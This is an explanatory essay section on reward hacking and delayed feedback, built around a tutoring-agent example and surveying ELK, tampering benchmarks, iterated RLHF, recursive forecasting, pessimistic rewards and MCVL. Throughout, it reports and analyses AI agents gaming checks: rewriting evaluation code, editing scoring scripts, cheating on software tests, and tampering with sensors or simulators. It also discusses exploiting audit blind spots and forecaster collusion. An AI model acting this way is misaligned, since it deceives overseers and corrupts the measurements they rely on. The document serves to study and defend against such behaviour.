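*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same loop as the tutoring example, with camera footage in place of exam results. A building's security system guards a diamond. A predictor takes recent camera images and a possible sequence of actions by the security system, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgements, and a search picks the actions with the best predicted judgements.

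Some of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still appear to show the diamond. A more accurate predictor doesn't help, because it would correctly predict that footage. Greater accuracy even makes it easier for the search to find actions that reliably produce misleading footage.

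Extra cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues think using many independent sensors is sensible. But they don't want to rely on the sensors, because a powerful enough search may find a way to fool them all. They also think it's dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

Footage of happy people could mislead in several ways. The data may not come from the camera, the camera may be pointing at a moving picture, or the people may be actors. An exam record can mislead too, since somebody could alter the marks or sit the exam in a pupil's place. Such deceptions look normal only because somebody has worked to make them so. A plan chosen at random would rarely produce one, but a search for plans with high scores might.

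### What the forecaster would have to report

To correctly predict the footage after a theft, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a reporter, an extra part of the model that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Similarly, a tutoring forecaster would have to report whether the pupils will understand algebra, as well as whether they will pass.

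Developers could train the reporter on simple cases where people know the answer, but two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. An honest reporter translates the predictor's information into terms people understand. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool people, which is when the owner most needs an honest answer. If people sometimes label the training cases wrongly, the human simulator scores better than the honest reporter because it reproduces their mistakes.

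Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. First, if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator. For example, if teachers regularly mistake fluent recitation for understanding, an optimal agent will also report fluent recitation as understanding. Second, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a method that judges agents only by their behaviour cannot guarantee an honest one. The second theorem shows that a dishonest agent is possible, not that one is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes one such approach, which tries to distinguish a safe diamond from a tampered camera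 by the reason behind the prediction.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the training data instead. Developers would rewrite an ordinary claim as a record that somebody made it, and treat the claim's truth as a hidden fact that might explain the record. In tutoring, "the exam board recorded a pass" would be an observation and "the pupil understands algebra" a hidden fact. Developers could then ask the predictor for the probability that the pupil understands algebra, which would be 30% under the leaked-paper plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem, since the predictor might hold information that it cannot express in words. Their safety argument also does not cover agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

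Experiments suggest that detecting tampering is possible but unreliable. For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) wrote thousands of short programs in which a "robber" may remove a diamond from a list. Three measurements check the list's contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". In some programs the diamond is gone but all three measurements are still positive, for instance because a hard rock has replaced it and other code fakes the other two.

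One method for detecting tampering uses cases in which the measurements disagree, on the assumption that somebody has probably tried to tamper and partly failed. It trains a simple classifier to recognise such cases from a language model's internal activity, then applies the classifier to cases where all the measurements agree. This worked well on the diamond programs and was the best method, though far from perfect, on a set of stories about AI systems told to make a profit. On the most realistic task, spotting faulty programs that pass all their tests, every method did much worse than a classifier trained on the true answers. The models were small by today's standards. The researchers also wrote the tampering themselves, so an agent that searched for undetectable tampering could be harder to catch.

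### A capable agent with a fixed reward

Developers can correct a reward after they find a loophole in it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much developers would have to specify in advance to make a reward safe for a very capable agent.

In their model, a policy π leads to outcome o with probability ρ(o | π). People's true reward for that outcome is r\*(o), which lies between −1 and 1, but the agent receives a proxy reward r̂(o). Both depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. The agent knows ρ exactly and chooses the policy that maximises

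Σ ρ(o | π) r̂(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The agent therefore makes no errors about the consequences of its actions, and any harm comes from the difference between r̂ and r\*.

Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. W₀ is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or about what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably just fall over, so W₀ is roughly the value of leaving things as they are. W₁ is the best average true reward from a capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect W₁ to be near zero and far below W₀, because such an agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. If s is the standard deviation of the true reward in that second case, a catastrophe is an average true reward below some threshold T,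 where

W₁ + s/2 ≤ T ≤ W₀.

The word can therefore cover fairly mild failures. If T equals W₀, anything worse than a useless agent counts as a catastrophe.

They give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The measured results improve, but the risk of a huge blackout grows. An incompetent agent would have struggled to get its code changes accepted.

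### How much information a safe reward needs

Write b for W₁ + s/2. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the average true reward is at least T, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × [T log(T/b) + (1 − T) log((1 − T)/(1 − b))].

The mutual information I(r\*; r̂) is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. It cannot exceed the number of bits the developers used to convey what they want. For each outcome, an informed agent has a highest achievable probability of bringing it about in each environment it might face. Averaging that probability over the environments gives one number per outcome, and p is the largest of these numbers.

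A simple case shows where the bound comes from. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, and the outcomes fall at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, but the developers must fix the reward before anyone knows which. The agent then chooses the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. For this choice to be safe half the time, the proxy's top outcome must be safe in about half of the groups, whereas by chance it would be safe in only 1%. That requires at least 2.33 bits per group, or 2.33 million bits in total.

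This is only about 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by supposing that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the developers would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the expression in square brackets counts only the bits needed to find a safe outcome, and a long description can contain many details that don't matter. For that expression to reach one terabyte with T = 0.5, b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. b could be that small if almost every possible future is worthless, but the theorem doesn't establish that it is.

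The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one leaked paper is bad gives no information about any other. A second theorem lets the developers sort outcomes into groups known to have equal value, with p now referring to reaching a group, but values in different groups remain independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may barely change the bound, because similar outcomes can often be reached in the same circumstances. But suppose one group contains every school year in which pupils sit an unseen paper under supervision. An agent could nearly always reach that group, so 1/p would be close to 1 and the bound would be small. The developers would still have to define "unseen" and "supervision" well enough to leave no loopholes.

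The assumption that an agent exactly maximises its reward fits a tutoring agent poorly, because training reinforces only what the agent happens to try. The agent might learn to drill pupils on likely questions, but it writes plans that teachers carry out, so it has little opportunity to cause anything like a blackout. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether an agent that stops learning before deployment would keep acting as if it were maximising its reward.

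A fixed objective is more realistic, because developers freeze the forecaster during training. They can change it between runs, however, and Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward continually as people observe the agent and answer its questions, a case their theorem doesn't cover. A year's delay before the exam slows only some of these updates, since a teacher who sees the agent write a plan involving a stolen exam paper can object that day.

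### The right amount of optimisation

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Let P₀ be an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. A limited agent chooses the mixture P that maximises

λ × (average proxy reward) − (KL divergence of P from P₀).

A larger λ means stronger optimisation, so λ plays the role of 1/β in the earlier KL penalty. However few bits the developers can convey, some proxy and some λ above zero give an average true reward higher than W₀. When there are finitely many policies and outcomes, this requires only that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in true value.

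The proof uses a proxy made of a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. As λ rises from zero, the true reward initially changes at a rate equal to the average covariance between the proxy and the true reward across the starting policies. The covariance is positive for this proxy, so a little optimisation increases the true reward. The theorem doesn't specify how much optimisation to use or how large the gain will be, and it doesn't cover every proxy developers might have.

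The same calculation applies to exam results. Suppose all the forecasts are exact, and an untrained agent writes a weak plan 50% of the time, the honest plan 49.9% of the time and the leaked-paper plan 0.1% of the time. Under the weak plan, half the pupils understand and the same half pass.

| Strength of optimisation (λ) | Leaked-paper plans | Forecast and actual pass rate | Pupils who understand |
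|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 68.2% | 66.8% |
| 20 | 22.6% | 75.4% | 60.7% |
| 40 | 97.8% | 94.4% | 30.9% |

Understanding rises and then falls as optimisation gets stronger, like the gold reward in the overoptimisation experiments, even though the forecaster makes no errors. Moderate optimisation helps because it mostly replaces weak plans with honest ones. But a developer who saw only forecasts and exam results would choose the strongest optimisation.

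### Delay gives time to tamper and time to check

A long delay gives an agent more opportunities to affect the record. If there is a 1% chance each week that an unguarded way to get the exam paper appears, the chance of at least one in 40 weeks is 33%. An agent that keeps acting during the year can also combine steps that look harmless separately, as the agent in the camera gridworld did on a small scale. In the post on recursive forecasting, Arun warns that optimising any measurable long-term outcome risks deliberate and coherent tampering. One of the post's examples is a forecast of which method will be best at detecting misaligned AI. If developers measure success on models they have built to be misaligned, the forecaster has an incentive to recommend a method that works on those models, even if it misses real misalignment.

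AI agents already interfere with much quicker measurements. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists cases of agents rewriting their evaluation code to report success. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the evaluator METR could not reliably measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

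On the other hand, a delay leaves time for audits. Suppose an audit detects a leaked paper with probability c and the exam board then cancels the results. The leaked-paper plan's recorded pass rate falls to 95% × (1 − c), which is below the honest plan's 70% if c is more than about 26%. An audit that misses most leaks could therefore still make the honest plan more rewarding, provided the forecaster predicts the post-audit results.

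The average detection rate can be misleading, however. Suppose there are two ways to get the paper, and the audit detects one 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average is 50%, but an agent with a perfect forecaster learns to use the method the audit usually misses, which has a recorded pass rate of 85.5%.

The audit must also be outside the agent's control. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) makes this point after its agents got round an experimental restriction. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave language-model agents machine-learning tasks and let them edit the script that calculated their scores. The agents tried to change the scoring in about half of the runs without being told to. Using a protected outside copy of the script eliminated the inflated scores, but made the typical run 25% to 31% longer. The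 study used only two open models and three tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often stronger agents would do this.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks. Outside scoring didn't stop the ones that read the test answers during training, so the researchers had to block access to the answers as well.

A delay also lets the school use measures left out of the reward, such as an unannounced oral test or the pupils' results in the next year's course. *Some hacky ELK ideas* suggests that held-out measurements work best when faking them takes different work from faking the others. A leaked exam paper would be little help in an oral test on different problems. As long as the oral test doesn't influence training, the agent gains nothing from plans that distort it. If developers use its results to train the forecaster or to choose between agents, later agents will have a reason to distort the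 oral test too.

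## Correcting the forecaster and limiting the agent when results arrive late

When an agent learns to exploit a reward model, developers usually collect fresh labels on the agent's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on them. This works well for blind spots. Once some pupils have followed a plan of 20 past papers and fewer than half the pupils have passed, the records contain the cases the forecaster was missing.

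Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this about once a week at Anthropic. Their reward models had become less reliable at high scores, which they put down to a lack of examples there. They asked crowdworkers to compare answers from their best current chatbots, then trained new reward models and chatbots on the old and new comparisons together. To check that the fresh answers helped, and not just the extra data, they trained two chatbots on equally large sets of about 44,000 comparisons. One set contained only answers from early models, while two-thirds of the other came from models optimised against a reward model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot.

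Developers now make corrections much faster where feedback is quick. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes programming software, can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, every five hours. The reward comes from how users respond, mostly within an hour of an edit, so the company doesn't need to forecast it. Composer still learned to exploit loopholes. The team discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to avoid bad scores by issuing one on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The team spotted both problems and changed the reward.

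Frequent correction also makes better use of each label. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared training schedules at Google DeepMind, using a large reward model in place of human raters. One schedule collected all the labels before training the chatbot, another retrained everything after every 25,600 comparisons, and a third updated both the chatbot and its reward model after every 64. More frequent updates gave better results. The best method, which also chose the most informative answers to label, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the first schedule's results with 200,000.

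Retraining reduces overoptimisation but doesn't eliminate it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling, reward-model training and policy training, again with a larger model providing the labels instead of people. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy had diverged about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, the gold reward stayed above its starting level even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained with every method the team tried.

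They found that training the reward model on data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest data. They also found it safest to restart the policy from its original version in each round, because a policy that had badly overoptimised was hard to recover. A tutoring agent that has learned to write nothing but past-paper plans may therefore be worth discarding, even after developers have corrected the forecaster.

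### How many corrections fit into a training run

Suppose a training run lasts 90 days. In each cycle, pupils follow the agent's plans, and once the results arrive, the developers retrain the forecaster and continue training the agent. If results take a day, the developers can complete about 90 cycles. If results take 30 days, they can complete three, and the third correction arrives just as the run ends. If results take a year, they can't complete any, because even the first day's results arrive 275 days after the run ends.

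Starting new pupils on new plans every day would help a little when the delay is 30 days. From day 30, some results would arrive daily, but they would reflect the agent's behaviour a month earlier. If the agent began to exploit a new blind spot on day 40, the first evidence would arrive on day 70. With an annual exam, even these daily results would be impossible, because all the results arrive together.

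The exam results are still useful for the next run, but four rounds like those of Wolf and colleagues would then take four years. The developers would probably replace the language model behind the agent in that time. A new model may write different plans and exploit different errors, so the corrections collected for the old model might not cover those errors.

Some errors can be corrected before the outcome is known. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models, describes regular audits of what the models did during training. When a separate grading agent confirmed that an attempt had exploited a loophole, the developers set its reward to zero. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts throughout, though that figure excludes any exploits the grader missed. The approach suits errors that are visible in the plan itself. A teacher could reject a year of nothing but past papers without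 waiting for exam results, but would have trouble spotting a reasonable-looking plan whose forecast is 15 points too high.

### Forecasting the next forecast

In April 2026 Arun proposed recursive forecasting on the Redwood Research blog as a way to get feedback sooner. If every reward has to arrive within a month, developers can check one-month forecasts against events but have to rate longer ones by how convincing they look. Arun worries that a model trained this way might produce long-term forecasts that merely look impressive, even if it could make good ones.

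Recursive forecasting replaces one long forecast with a chain of short ones. For a tutoring plan that runs from September to an exam in June, it could work like this:

1. In September, the forecaster predicts what its own forecast will be in December.
2. In December, the developers score the September forecast against the new one, and the forecaster predicts its March forecast.
3. In March, they score the December forecast in the same way, and the forecaster predicts the exam result itself.
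4. In June, they score the March forecast against the result.

If the three forecasts are 60%, 66% and 72%, and the pupil passes, the squared errors are 0.0036, 0.0036 and 0.0784.

We can see why to expect honest forecasts by working backwards from the exam. The March forecast has the lowest expected squared error if it equals the pupil's true chance of passing. Suppose that by March half of similar pupils will have an 80% chance and the other half a 50% chance. The best December forecast by the same measure is the average, 65%, which is also the pupil's chance of passing as of December. The same argument then applies to September. It depends on scoring the last forecast against the exam result, because otherwise the forecaster could answer 75% every time and get a perfect score at every link.

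The arrangement closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning for estimating how good a situation is before the final result arrives. Its update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, and V is the estimated value of each. The reward received between them is r, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. In the tutoring chain, r is zero before the exam and γ is 1. If V is 60% in September and 70% in December, an α of 0.1 moves the September estimate to 61%. At the last step, the exam result replaces r + γV(s′).

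Temporal difference learning trains a predictor, whereas Arun mainly aims to give a model that can already forecast well a reason to do so, by explaining in advance how it will be scored. Arun's method might therefore work before any training, provided the model believes the developers will score it as promised, but Arun reports no experiments.

In the 90-day run, monthly links would allow three rounds of feedback even though the exam is a year away. But pupils must follow the plans, or the forecaster will get no new information between forecasts.

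### Errors that survive the chain

The chain of forecasts works best on mistakes that show up before the exam. If a plan of 20 past papers leaves pupils visibly confused by December, the December forecast falls, and the September forecast is corrected within three months.

Suppose instead that these pupils seem to be doing well until the exam. The forecasts are 90% in September, December and March, although only 45% will pass. Comparing the September forecast with December's, and December's with March's, shows no error, so the exam result in June corrects only the March forecast. If developers relied on the chain alone, the December forecast would improve in the second school year and the September forecast in the third. Scoring the September forecast directly against the exam would correct it in the first year. Developers can do both, and if one model makes all the forecasts, correcting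 its March forecast may also change its September forecast. Comparing successive forecasts gives feedback sooner, but developers still have to wait until June for the exam result.

A shared bias can also build up. In an example based on Arun's, the forecaster slightly prefers high forecasts, so it chooses p to maximise its expected score plus a small bonus b × p. If the score is the negative squared error and the next forecast averages q, the best choice is

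p = q + b/2.

With b = 0.04, every forecast is two percentage points above the one it predicts. If a pupil has a 60% chance, a direct forecast would be 62%, but the first of ten monthly forecasts would be 80%. Under the log score, the same kind of preference multiplies small probabilities. With b = 0.1, a chain of ten forecasts turns a 1% chance into a forecast of about 2.8%.

Arun expects training to correct such a bias quickly, because every link exposes and penalises part of it. But the penalties are small. Ten errors of two points add 10 × 0.02² = 0.004 to the total squared error, whereas one error of 20 points would add 0.04. The same overall error is therefore penalised only a tenth as much when it is spread across the chain.

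Arun warns that the forecasts become much less reliable when developers use them to train a policy. Besides the risk of tampering with the final measurement, Arun suggests that the forecaster might collude with later copies of itself to make good scores easier to get. It has few ways to do this if it only answers the same question repeatedly, but an agent that acts between forecasts has many more, such as setting the easy mock exam described earlier. Recursive forecasting is therefore better suited to checking a forecaster on plans that people are already following than to supplying the agent's reward.

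### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

If developers can't correct the forecaster in time, they can limit how far the agent may rely on it. One limit is a KL budget, which Aouad and colleagues would let grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Such a budget restricts useful changes to the agent as well as harmful ones. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports coding experiments in which a model trained without such a limit exploited its grader 49.8% of the time. A stronger KL penalty suppressed this, but mostly by preventing the model from learning, and its accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

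A more selective limit lowers the reward only where the forecaster is unsure. Researchers call this pessimism. The simplest version gives the agent

f − λs,

where s is the standard deviation of the forecast error for that kind of plan and λ is the strength of the penalty.

In the earlier example with two pools of 100 plans, s was 0.5 for familiar plans and 2 for unusual ones, and the best forecasts averaged 2.80 and 5.61. After the penalty they average 2.80 − 0.5λ and 5.61 − 2λ. The familiar plan comes out ahead only when

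λ > (5.61 − 2.80) / (2 − 0.5) ≈ 1.87.

With λ = 1, the agent would still usually choose the unusual plan, which is worth about half as much. The threshold also rises as the agent searches more plans, because extreme errors become easier to find.

| Plans in each pool | Penalty strength λ needed to favour familiar plans |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 1.87 |
| 1,000 | 2.42 |

A penalty that worked in a small test may therefore be too weak for a full training run. The shrunk forecasts described earlier don't have this problem, but to use them developers need to know both how much the plans' true values vary and how large the errors are.

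The penalty should cover only uncertainty about a plan's average result, because chance in individual pupils' results gives the agent nothing to exploit.

### Good ideas that the penalty rejects

Suppose the unusual plans use a new teaching method that adds 2 points to the value of each, but their forecasts are unchanged. The unusual plan with the highest forecast is now worth 3.12 on average, compared with 2.24 for the familiar alternative. With λ = 3, the agent still chooses the familiar plan and gives up 0.88 points on average. No pupil tries the new method, so the forecaster has no results from which to learn that it works.

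Asghari and colleagues use uncertainty to choose which data to collect, not to lower the chatbot's reward. Their reward model includes 100 small networks. For each prompt, the chatbot writes 16 answers, and the system collects a comparison of the two whose ranking produces the most disagreement among the networks.

A school could combine the two uses by training the agent with a penalty while giving a few uncertain plans to small groups of volunteers. If 30 pupils follow the plan of 20 past papers and 45% would pass on average, the observed pass rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points. A trial of that size could easily rule out a forecast of 90%, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a plan with a 60% pass rate from one with a 70% pass rate. Larger forecasting errors take fewer pupils to detect. The results would still take a year, and the school would need good reason to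 think the trial was fair to the pupils.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The penalty moves the problem from the forecast to the estimate of the forecast's error. If the forecaster's estimate of s is 1 for unusual plans but the true value is 2, the agent prefers those plans until λ reaches about 5.6.

The penalty can fail even if the forecaster underestimates its uncertainty about only a few plans. Suppose it gives six of the 100 unusual plans the small s that belongs to familiar ones. As noted earlier, the best forecast among six unusual plans is on average slightly above the best among 100 familiar ones. Both groups now carry the same penalty, so raising λ doesn't help. The agent therefore has reason to look for plans whose uncertainty the forecaster underestimates, as well as plans whose value it overestimates.

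Several forecasters trained on the same records can share a blind spot. They may all predict 90% for the plan of 20 past papers, and their agreement would look like confidence.

### Evidence on ensembles and pessimistic rewards

Developers often estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, meaning several reward models trained for the same task. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random starting point. They combined the scores in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

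In the experiments, 25% of the training labels were deliberately made wrong to imitate human disagreement. When the best of up to 12,500 answers was selected, averaging the reward models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two pessimistic rules did not. With reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Combining pessimism with a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably hurting performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which did hurt performance. Taking the lowest score can also cause good answers to be rejected, since only one model has to score them too low.

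These results were encouraging, but the five models shared all their data, so their disagreement would tend not to reveal gaps in that data. In a 2024 paper that Wolf and colleagues cite, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Wolf and colleagues' ensembles combined reward models from successive rounds of retraining. Averaging the scores of small reward models did no better than using the latest model alone, but with larger models, both averaging and taking the lowest score came close to the best method, which was to pool all the data.

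Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are special or approximate cases of one formula. If r is the uncertain reward and β the strength of the KL penalty, the pessimistic reward is

−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E averages over the rewards the developers consider possible. Suppose two equally trusted forecasters give a plan 90% and 50%. With β = 1, the formula gives 68%, slightly below their average of 70%. With β = 0.1, it gives 57%, and as β approaches zero it approaches the lower forecast, 50%. An agent with more freedom to move away from its starting policy therefore calls for more pessimism. The formula still needs a realistic spread of possible rewards, and two forecasters that both say 90% give it nothing to subtract.

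Yu and colleagues used a single reward model, rather than comparing several, and lowered the scores of unfamiliar answers. To identify these, they trained a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activity, and treated an answer as unfamiliar when the network predicted badly. On the school maths problems described earlier, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% when choosing among 512 answers, and raised peak accuracy to 82.6%.

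The penalty protected less well on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks that the small network had not trained on. Accuracy peaked at 18.5% and fell to 11.0% with 512 answers. That was much better than the 1.7% from the reward model alone, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%. The penalty could not make up for a reward that was mostly misleading. This is a reason for a tutoring developer to compare any trained agent with a simple rule such as "use the most common plan for pupils like this".

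*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) takes a more direct approach, training the reward model to give the policy's outputs low scores while the policy tries to raise them. The aim is to make the KL penalty unnecessary. A tutoring forecaster trained this way would still have to fit the old exam results, but it would tend to predict low scores for plans those results don't cover, including good plans.

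### Testing an experience before learning from it

An agent can also refuse to learn from a suspicious reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) introduces such a method, MCVL, for agents that store their experiences and learn from them repeatedly. Each experience consists of a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation.

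When a reward differs noticeably from what the agent's own reward model predicted, MCVL makes two copies of the agent. It trains one with the new experience and one without, for the same number of steps. It then runs both copies and scores each with the reward model and value estimates the agent had before the test. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

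For example, in Box Moving, a small grid game, the agent should push a box up, but one tile gives a false bonus of 5 points. A copy of the agent trained on the bonus keeps returning to the tile and pushes the box down. The agent's existing estimates give this behaviour a lower value than pushing the box up, so the agent discards the experience.

The team tested MCVL in four grid games and with three simulated robots, running each test ten times. The robots' false rewards included 50 points for holding an arm still in one small region and bonuses for triggering faulty sensors. Ordinary agents learned to exploit the false rewards. In all seven environments, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. For the robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

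If the estimate of each copy's true performance is never wrong by more than ε, accepting an experience can't make the agent worse than rejecting it by more than 2ε. Let J₁ and J₀ be the true performance of the copies with and without the experience, and Ĵ₁ and Ĵ₀ the estimates. Acceptance means Ĵ₁ ≥ Ĵ₀, so

J₁ ≥ Ĵ₁ − ε ≥ Ĵ₀ − ε ≥ J₀ − 2ε.

The bound covers one experience at a time, and small losses could in principle add up over many.

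MCVL relies on a starting estimator that developers can trust. In the grid games, the agents first trained in versions without the loophole, and the robots started with random movements that were unlikely to trigger the false rewards. In Box Moving, MCVL without this initial training did no better than an ordinary agent, but with 300 steps of initial training, all ten runs avoided the false bonus.

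Opryshko and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They froze the reward model after this preparation and trained the agent on its predictions, without testing any experiences. Surprisingly, this agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments. The method is close to the tutoring loop, and the result shows that a frozen model can be good enough. But the method failed badly in a game where the model was inaccurate. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted reward rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

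MCVL would be hard to apply to tutoring. It detects rewards that conflict with an estimate the developers already trust, but the tutoring agent's reward comes from the forecaster itself. If developers also used that forecaster to compare the two copies, the same error would favour the 20-paper plan again. They would need a second estimator that doesn't share the error, and a way to run the copies. Most of the team's tests ran them in the real game or simulator, but no comparable simulator of a pupil's year exists.

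### Which remedy addresses which failure

The table also includes remedies from earlier parts of the tutoring example, such as MONA, which stops an agent from gaining through its effect on later rewards.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it requires | Use when exam results take a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking forecasts | Chance errors | Knowledge of how errors differ between kinds of plan | Available at once, from old records |
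| Retraining on the agent's results | Blind spots the agent has exploited | Pupils who followed the agent's plans | One correction a year |
| Recursive forecasting | Errors that show before the exam | Pupils following the plans, and a final result | Feedback every few months, but slow on errors the forecasts share |
| Uncertainty penalties and ensembles | Chance errors, and gaps the forecaster recognises | Uncertainty estimates that hold for new plans | Available at once, at the cost of some good ideas |
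| KL budget | Errors that grow as the agent changes | A starting agent whose plans the forecaster judges well | Available at once, but the right size is hard to check |
| MCVL | Rewards that conflict with a trusted estimate | Clean starting data and usually a simulator | Impractical without a simulator of pupils |
| MONA | Actions that make later rewards easier to get | An overseer who can judge single steps | Available at once |
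| Separate forecasts for each response | Forecasts that change the outcome | Knowledge of how people react | Possible, but hard to check before the exam |
| Audits and measures kept out of training | Manipulated exam results | Checks outside the agent's control | The delay gives time to carry them out |

Retraining the forecaster can increase an agent's reward for manipulating a measure. If the training data include no leaked exam papers, the forecaster may predict too low a pass rate for a plan that gives pupils a leaked paper, and an uncertainty penalty would reduce the plan's reward further. After one year in which 95% of the pupils with the leaked paper passed, the retrained forecaster predicts 95% with confidence, and the penalty nearly vanishes. Developers who retrain on exam results therefore need to finish the audit first and correct or remove any results the audit finds to be false.

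Penalties and budgets have to hold for the whole year before the exam results arrive, while the agent can keep searching for their weak points. Once the results are in, the developers can measure how far each kind of plan fell short of its forecast and use this to set the next year's penalties. They can do this only for plans that some pupils followed, so the choice of which uncertain plans to try this year limits what they can correct next year.
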